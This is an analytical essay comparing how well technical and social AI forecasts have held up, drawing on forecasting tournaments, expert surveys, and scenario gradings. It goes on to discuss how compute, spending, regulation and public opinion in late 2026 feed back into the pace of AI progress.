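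The most serious problem for the comparison is that the data over-represent successful technologies. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries, and their 31 include neither nuclear power nor genetically modified crops. Farmer and Lafond also excluded nuclear power from their cost forecasts. A forecaster who used only these two studies would learn how quickly successful technologies spread and how steadily their costs fall, but not how likely it is that costs will rise or voters will reject a technology. These omissions make both technical progress and society's response look more predictable than they are. The effect is probably larger for society's response, because the diffusion data include no cases of outright rejection.

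The Japanese surveys largely avoid this problem, because experts wrote down the topics before anyone knew which would succeed. About 30% never came about, even in part. That figure can't be applied directly to AI, because AI has many uses, and some could fail for technical reasons or be banned while the rest spread quickly. Europe, for example, rejected genetically modified seeds but kept buying genetically modified animal feed.

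## Which AI forecasts have missed by more, the technical or the social ones?

Enough AI forecasts have now resolved to check them directly rather than rely on older technologies, which are only a rough guide. Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it, and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Their biggest misses were technical, especially in mathematics. But in the one survey that asked the same people both kinds of question, the social forecasts were less accurate. That survey had only two social questions, and an out-of-date figure explains about half of the error on one of them.

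### A tournament from before ChatGPT

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered forecasting questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

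Their largest errors about AI were on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results that AI reached, including its gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

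| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models produced all four results in the table, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the results had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

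Participants were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Both technologies need subsidies and willing buyers as well as good engineering, so it is hard to tell whether these errors were about technology or society.

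Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Many questions about society over a year or two are like this, so a forecaster can do well on them by expecting little change, but that approach does badly on AI benchmarks.

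The AI results the institute reports all measure technical progress. They show that participants underestimated that progress, but they can't show whether the same people would have done better or worse at forecasting adoption, law or public opinion.

### Putting unlike errors on one scale

Test scores, dollars of revenue and percentages of voters have no common unit. One solution is to ignore the units and look at the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If that probability is *p*, the forecaster's surprise, in bits, is

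**−log₂ p**

An event with a probability of 1/2 gives one bit of surprise when it happens, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. The olympiad result surprised superforecasters by 5.4 bits and experts by 3.5. Across the four AI results, the average was 3.7 bits for superforecasters and 2.2 for experts.

This works well for yes-or-no questions but less well when the answer is a number. Someone who expects a score between 50% and 90% gives a tiny probability to any exact score, even if the forecast is excellent. A better measure for such questions is where in the forecaster's range the outcome fell. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, calculated the probability that each forecast gave to a result no higher than the actual one. A value of 0.5 means the outcome landed on the forecaster's median, and 0.98 means it was far higher than expected.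 If forecasters are well calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions. If the values bunch near 1, the forecasters tend to guess too low.

Open Philanthropy had commissioned the tournament from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias. But Prieto sorted the questions by type and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but by too little to rule out chance. Forecasts that were too high were often far too high. Outcomes fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, they would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times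 as often as below the 10th.

Prieto gives good reasons not to rely on this pattern, even though it fits the view that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run physical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The error on the economic questions has since reversed direction.

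### One questionnaire with both kinds of question

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, which made the group far more bullish than economists or superforecasters. The questions covered five benchmarks, the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models, the revenue of three AI companies, and public concern. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

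Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
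| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

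The revenue figures are annualised (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). The OSWorld range figure may be based on an earlier result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later corrected.

The median benchmark forecast was almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for SWE-Bench Verified. The social forecasts also missed in both directions. Revenue was 1.9 times its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast.

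Which forecast missed by the most depends on the scale. In percentage points, the Cybench forecast was off by 20 and the public concern forecast by only 1.4. But percentage points make the error on public concern look trivial, when the forecast rise from 0.4% to 2% would have been a fivefold increase. Odds treat small and large percentages more evenly. The median Cybench forecast gave odds of 62 to 38 that AI would solve a task, and the outcome was 82 to 18, which is 2.8 times as high. On the same measure, the public concern forecast was off by a factor of 3.2, and the forecasts for OSWorld and SWE-Bench Verified by about 1.8 and 1.7.

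The respondents' ranges allow the fairest comparison, because they account for how uncertain each respondent was. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, almost exactly the share that should have. For the two social questions, the average was 65%. Respondents were therefore about as uncertain about the technology as they should have been, but too confident about revenue and public concern.

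This evidence is weaker than it looks. All 111 people who gave a valid range for revenue were forecasting the same number, so one unexpected year could make most of them wrong together. Revenue is also partly a technical outcome, since customers pay more for models that work better. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began using revenue as one way to forecast when AI will be able to replace human programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). If revenue counts as technical, the averages become 77% for technical questions and 73% for the one remaining social question, a gap of only four points.

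### Why the survey's forecasters went wrong

The revenue question gave respondents an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have brought the later figure to $21.8 billion. The actual total was 1.4 times that. The old figure thus accounts for about half of the miss, and unexpectedly fast growth for the rest.

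Even Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, made this mistake. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark, slightly overestimated public concern, and underestimated revenue, which she put at about $17 billion. She notes that people are usually thought to do the reverse, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating AI's usefulness in the real world.

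A social misjudgement can spoil a technical forecast, as happened with Cybench, a hacking test. AI companies published high scores on it, though some respondents had expected them not to because the scores would attract scrutiny. A similar belief may have contributed to one of the errors about OpenAI's risk levels. The median respondent gave a 30% probability that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks the main reason for the error was that respondents underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise in biology. Respondents did better on hacking and on models' ability to act autonomously, giving probabilities of 60% and 65% to increases that happened. A fourth question, about persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework.

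On public concern, a few respondents expected job losses and safety fears to raise the share of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem above 5%, but it hardly changed. In a single poll of 1,000 people, 0.6% is six people, so the outcome is also weak evidence of how worried Americans were. Someone can worry about AI and still name the cost of living as the top problem.

The survey's second edition, which closed on 25 January 2026, covers benchmarks, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion, with outcomes due at the end of the year (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). One of Cotra's 2026 forecasts already looks low. She expected the three companies to reach $110 billion of annualised revenue in December, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July (Todd, 2026, *Recent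 AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

### Forecasts from the expert panel

Some technical forecasts in LEAP's monthly surveys have missed within weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP's members forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out under the post that this meant five problems out of 15, and that the best earlier models had solved one each. Each extra problem solved adds almost seven points on such a small test, so the error is less impressive than it sounds.

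The panel's error about longer tasks is more convincing. In April and May 2026, members forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long it takes a human expert. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most of the rise that the experts had expected over the remaining eight months of the year came in less than three weeks.

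Todd, a member of the panel, made the same error in his FrontierMath forecasts. He predicted that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says that early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

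The largest miss concerned unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. OpenAI released an AI solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given a 7% probability to this happening by the end of 2027.

LEAP's main adoption forecast has done better. In the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected generative AI to assist 4% of American working hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Todd gives the actual figure for the end of 2025 as 5.7%, about 1.4 times the forecast. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, shows the share rising from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026.

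If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach roughly 8% at the end of 2027 and 12% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by about 28% a year, it will reach 9% and 19% on those dates. For the experts' forecast of 18% in 2030 to be right, the share must therefore keep growing at close to that rate for four more years, but growth doesn't have to accelerate. Nothing so far suggests that their forecast will miss by as much as the benchmark forecasts did, although most of the forecast period is still to come.

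Forecasts of the wider economy have held up best. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and he judges that there have been none. This took little skill, because they were in effect predicting no change. A forecaster in 2024 who had seen the benchmark scores of 2026 would have predicted AI companies' revenue much better, but the unemployment rate hardly any better. Over two years, then, learning about technical progress removes little uncertainty about employment. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a similar answer about growth.

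The panel's view of AI's long-run importance has changed only slightly, even though its forecasts of AI's abilities were wrong. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is 9. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

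### Grading two scenarios

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In the most prominent appraisal, an informal one, Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take the post for a garbled but broadly reasonable history of the following four years. Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. The post's least accurate prediction was that AI propaganda and censorship would play a large role in politics. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* co-author as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". Like the survey respondents who expected a surge of public concern, Kokotajlo seems to have expected people to react to the technology sooner and more strongly than they did.

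*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions to be graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's own writers, compares the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation roughly illustrates the method. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had leading companies reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. The increase took six months instead of two, so it happened at about a third of the predicted pace. Because the method measures time, it can be applied to both test scores and share prices.

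Overall, they estimated in February 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. The figure depends on how they average. They first grouped the predictions into categories, and giving every prediction equal weight instead would have raised the February figure to 75%. The technical and commercial predictions did not divide neatly:

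| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38bn | about $65bn |
| First $500bn valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The last revenue comparison comes from Todd. The scenario described unusually rapid technical progress. In 2025 the technology advanced more slowly than the scenario described, while customers spent more. The scenario also correctly predicted that in 2025 AI personal assistants would struggle to find wide use while coding agents began to change programmers' work.

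By November 2026 the verdict on technical forecasts had reversed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which puts this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had put the probability of this below 4%. These forecasters follow the subject full time and had expected faster progress than almost anyone, yet they still underestimated it. The measure is partly social, since it also depends on how thoroughly Anthropic's researchers have adopted AI in their own work.

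### Questions that nobody asked or nobody could score

Resolved forecasts probably make the technology look harder to predict than society, but most of them are about the technology because technical questions are much easier to write. A benchmark has a published score that a forecaster can check the day a model comes out. The AI Digest survey had five questions about benchmarks, one about revenue, one about public opinion and none about law.

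People also tend to disagree about whether social forecasts came true. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. It counts 31 hits, 20 misses and eight partial successes for its 2018 to 2024 reports, and two hits, three misses and five partial successes for 2025. One hit was the prediction that a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard, which anyone can look up. One partial success was the prediction that local opposition to data centres would sway some American elections in 2026. Opposition became a campaign issue and critics of data centres won primaries, but the report came out before the general election, and even full results can't show why people voted as they did.

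LEAP's question about working hours has a milder form of the same problem. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* explains that it will resolve according to a later version of the St. Louis Fed study or a similar study that an expert panel selects. The data are workers' own reports of their AI use, and two reasonable surveys could easily differ by more than the forecast error. Broad technical questions are also hard to score. LEAP asked its members to predict how its panel would vote on the pace of AI progress because a vote can be counted. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal recommended asking directly how likely each pace of progress was, and adding separate questions that can be scored.

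The AI forecasts here also cover short periods, about three years for the oldest and one year or less for most. Laws, strikes and the reorganisation of firms usually take longer than that, so a forecast of little change will look accurate until those changes arrive. Nuclear forecasters in 1972 would also have scored well after one year. The record therefore can't show whether people are good at predicting society's response to AI or whether the response has yet to come.

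The 2022 tournament will allow a longer comparison, because it also has technical and social questions that resolve in 2030. Participants forecast the date of the first advanced AI known to the public, the share of adults in OECD countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output from software and information services. They also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

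## Can society's response change technical progress itself?

How fast AI improves depends partly on how people respond to it, which is easy to miss when technical and social forecasts are graded separately. Investors decide how much computing power AI developers can afford, electricity companies and local councils affect how soon developers can switch it on, and governments could forbid developers from using it. Many published timelines describe what would happen if nobody deliberately tried to slow AI down. Up to late 2026, spending on AI had probably affected the pace more than any other response, by speeding it up. Political opposition had grown quickly but had not measurably slowed development.

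### How money turns into progress

AI developers need computing power, or compute, both to train models and to run experiments on how to train better ones. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out what would happen if compute grew more slowly. They measure progress by the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that AI completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

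In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve as developers run more experiments, though new ideas may get harder to find over time. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same steady rate, the result is

**growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute**

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when developers use 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues treat all three as constants, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The doubling time would rise from seven months to 14, and over three years the time horizon would grow about sixfold instead of 35-fold.

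Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but differ in compute. A single value of γ fitted both families fairly well over a ten-thousand-fold range of compute, although the gains levelled off for the largest models. They don't consider the result decisive.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

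A company's spending plan depends on what customers buy, what lenders charge and whether investors keep believing in the company, so a loss of confidence in financial markets could delay an AI capability by years without any law or protest. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

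The link between money and progress would be weaker if AI systems did the research. Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that compute, and not the number of researchers, limits progress on algorithms. In an appendix they add research labour, with a weight α between zero and one:

**growth in time horizon = γ × [(1 + (1 − α)λ/β) × growth in compute + (αλ/β) × growth in labour]**

Suppose, for illustration, that λ/β is 1, α is 1/2, and compute and labour have been growing at the same rate. Halving the growth of compute alone would then slow progress by 37.5%. If AI also tripled the growth rate of research labour, progress would be 12.5% faster than before the compute slowdown. Investors' decisions would still affect the pace of progress but could no longer determine it.

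Forecasters disagree about how far this has already happened. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that experimental compute is a likely cause, but accepts METR's finding that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of the explanation. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration still depends heavily on how much money Anthropic can raise. A funding cut would slow Anthropic less if METR is right, though AI systems doing research also need chips.

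Society's response and technical progress also affect each other. Epoch AI's GATE model includes one such loop, in which economic growth pays for more compute, but leaves out another between forecasts and investment. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending most on AI infrastructure, together more than $300 billion a year, often make the boldest predictions about AI. Their forecasts justify the spending, and outsiders then cite the spending as evidence for the forecasts. Some companies may also spend because they fear a rival will build advanced AI first, whatever they believe about when it will arrive.

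### Chips, electricity and law

Money can buy more compute only if there are enough chips and enough power to run them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists chip production, energy, investment and recruitment as limits that could soon slow the growth of AI's inputs. In one version of the forecast, projecting slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff delayed the predicted arrival of a "superhuman coder" by about a year.

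Governments can tighten these limits without passing a law about AI. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The controls leave Chinese developers with less compute, which should make their next models weaker or later. They also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, so the effect could shrink or reverse over a decade. The best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones, but nobody can observe how close they would be without the controls.

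Local decisions about data centres and their electricity supply can delay technical progress. If a county refuses permission for a data centre, or a utility can't connect it for three years, the developer gets the compute later and so trains its next model later. The developer can usually build somewhere else, though, so one refusal delays the project and makes it more expensive but doesn't end it. Opposition would slow the whole industry only if it appeared in most of the places with spare power.

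Slow adoption can also hold back AI's abilities. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines usually doubt that AI that is superhuman at AI research would soon surpass experts in every field, because they think developers would first need to collect data from other fields. Hospitals, law firms and factories hold much of that data. If they are slow to use AI or unwilling to share their records, AI could stay worse at their work for longer. The delay could then look like a technical limit, even though slow adoption partly caused it.

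Laws could slow AI progress most directly by capping the size of training runs or pausing research. Requiring approval before release slows progress less than it appears to, because the developer could still use the unreleased model for its own research, although it would lose some revenue and have less money for the next model. In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, this internal use drives rapid progress, so a release rule could keep a powerful system from the public without delaying its successor much. Laws can also speed up progress, for example through subsidies or faster permits for power stations.

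Some of these routes reinforce each other, and others work against each other. Rapid progress attracts customers and investors, who pay for more progress, but it also frightens voters, who may demand limits. Forecasters who know that society's response affects progress therefore can't tell from that alone whether it will make AI arrive earlier or later.

### What timeline forecasts set aside

In the best-known surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task. They told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war that destroyed chip factories would clearly count as a disruption, and a treaty that halted large training runs probably would too, although respondents had to decide that for themselves. The median date of 2047 therefore assumes that nobody stops the research.

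Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report estimated the compute needed to train an AI system comparable to a human brain, and gave a median date of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra did not try to model "exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". That was reasonable for a report about compute, but readers often quoted the date as if it were unconditional.

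The AI Futures Project's current model leaves out deliberate slowing, but it does include several of the ordinary economic limits. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Even on that assumption, they differed widely about when AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
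|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The earliest and latest dates in the last column are 40 years apart, and none of that gap comes from different views about regulation. These three forecasters use the same model and work together, so people can be very unsure about the technology even when their forecasts leave out most of politics.

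The November update kept a similar condition. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI system that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They want to make the no-slowdown assumption false by persuading developers to pause, or at least slow down considerably, and governments to then agree internationally on limits.

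A forecast that assumes developers go as fast as possible can make all of the uncertainty look technical. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI could automate all programming by the end of 2028 under that assumption, and a 20% chance that a deliberate slowdown will prevent it. The conditional forecast is 70%, but the forecaster's estimate of what will actually happen is 56%. By the formula for two conditions that must both hold, technical progress accounts for 55% of the variance in the outcome, the slowdown for 32%, and their interaction for the rest.

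That calculation treats the slowdown as independent of progress, but it probably isn't. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 40% if AI is close to automating programming and 10% if it isn't. The average chance of a slowdown is then 31%, and a forecaster who multiplied the 70% chance that AI is close by the 69% chance of no slowdown would get 48%. The right answer is 42%, because slowdowns are more likely in the futures where they would make a difference. The forecaster's result would instead be too low if rapid progress mostly made governments more eager to win a race.

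Conditional forecasts are still useful, because a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. But it is a mistake to read these forecasts as unconditional predictions, or to compare them with an economist's forecast that already allows for wars, laws and recessions. They are also hard to grade. If companies had agreed to pause in December 2026, the forecast for 2027 would have become untestable rather than wrong.

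### Why the surveys give later dates for jobs than for tasks

In the 2023 survey, the median date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than the median date for machines outperforming people at every task. Both questions excluded adoption, so the gap isn't a forecast of slow adoption.

That makes the gap harder to explain. An occupation counted as automatable once machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Since jobs consist of tasks, it seems that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job.

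The likely explanation is how the survey led up to the two questions, which different groups answered. Respondents asked about occupations began by giving dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and were asked to name a job they expected to be among the last automated. They then had to date the automation of all occupations with that hard case fresh in mind. Respondents asked about tasks went straight to a single abstract milestone. People may also think of a job as including elements such as trust and responsibility, even when a survey asks them not to.

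The instability of the answers supports this. In the survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. The gap then shrank by 35 years in about twelve months, which would be odd if it measured anything that changes as slowly as institutions. Sarma and colleagues add that framing the same milestone differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

### What LEAP's members expect of human-level AI

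In the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was published in June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI will arrive and which factors would enable or block it by 2040. The highlights give the panel's dates but don't list the factors.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. These forecasts are far more cautious than the AI Futures Project's, and they concern a somewhat broader outcome than the automation of programming.

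The definition makes the forecast depend on society's response as well as on technical progress. AGI must be a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If a government kept a system this capable off the market, or its developer used it only in-house, it wouldn't count as AGI. A panel member who expects governments to restrict advanced AI should therefore give a later date than one who expects the same technical progress without restrictions.

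In the next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model and the chances of various harms from AI.

### The political response in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, American public opinion had turned against the speed of AI development. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported that 64% of American adults held this view, including majorities of both parties' supporters. Only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. The poll itself did not change the pace, but politicians who favour limits now have majority support, which they could not have assumed a few years earlier.

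The first test was the November 2026 congressional elections, in which Democrats won both houses by wide margins. They will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on data centres, and it expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judges that AI probably didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation has become much more likely. Any law would still need President Trump's signature. The new Congress has not met, so the elections have not yet changed the pace of development.

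By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest in controlling the pace of progress by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

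Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028. In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, AI has already replaced human AI researchers by then. In LEAP's forecast, AGI is still decades away. Whether such a law could affect the outcome therefore depends on which technical forecast is right.

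The White House acted sooner but asked for less. On 29 September, companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. These commitments don't limit how fast the companies may train models. An auditor's finding could persuade a company to delay a model, but this had not happened by early December.

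Local opposition to data centres is the part of society's response that affects compute most directly. The tracking project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in roughly the next three months. These figures are over a year old, and they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. A delayed project may open only a few months late, and a cancelled one may move to another county. Even so, the figures are large compared with the roughly $300 billion a year that the biggest technology companies were spending on AI infrastructure.

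This opposition has not yet visibly slowed AI as a whole. The computing power of chips sold each quarter was still doubling about every nine months in mid-2026, and AI progress sped up during the year. But data centres take years to build, so refusals in 2025 would mostly reduce the compute available in 2027 and later. Opposition could also have raised costs or pushed projects abroad without reducing the total computing power sold.

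Spending on AI products has had a clearer effect. AI companies' revenue has grown unexpectedly fast, and it helps pay for chips and experiments. So far, the use of AI has probably changed the pace of progress more than opposition to it has.

### When a forecast changes its own outcome

Forecasts are also part of society's response, because investors, officials and AI companies read them. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts of AI can attract money and talented researchers, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones can reduce investment or make people complacent.

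The sociologist Robert Merton described the basic mechanism in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), in which people act on a false belief and thereby make it true. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to collapse and hurry to withdraw their money. Because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the bank does collapse.

Moore's Law is the closest parallel in computing. It began as a 1960s observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The industry later built its shared technology plans around it, and companies expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind. Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Sarma and colleagues recount. But belief alone couldn't have kept it going, because engineers still had to find a way to make each generation of chips. Similarly, a forecast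 of rapid AI progress could help bring about the spending it assumes, but researchers would still have to find training methods that work.

A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a forecast of disaster persuades people to prevent it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that an accurate public forecast can still exist if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, so that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump. On a square graph with the forecast on one axis and the resulting outcome on the other, both covering the range between those limits, the outcomes form an unbroken curve from one side to the other. The curve must cross the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, at least once. A forecaster who announces the value at that crossing will be right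 after people have reacted to it.

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 40% if nobody reacted, and every ten points of forecast risk leads to precautions that cut the true risk by five points. A public forecast of 40% would then lower the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% would lower it only to 30%. The correct public forecast is about 26.7%, because the precautions it prompts reduce the risk to that same level.

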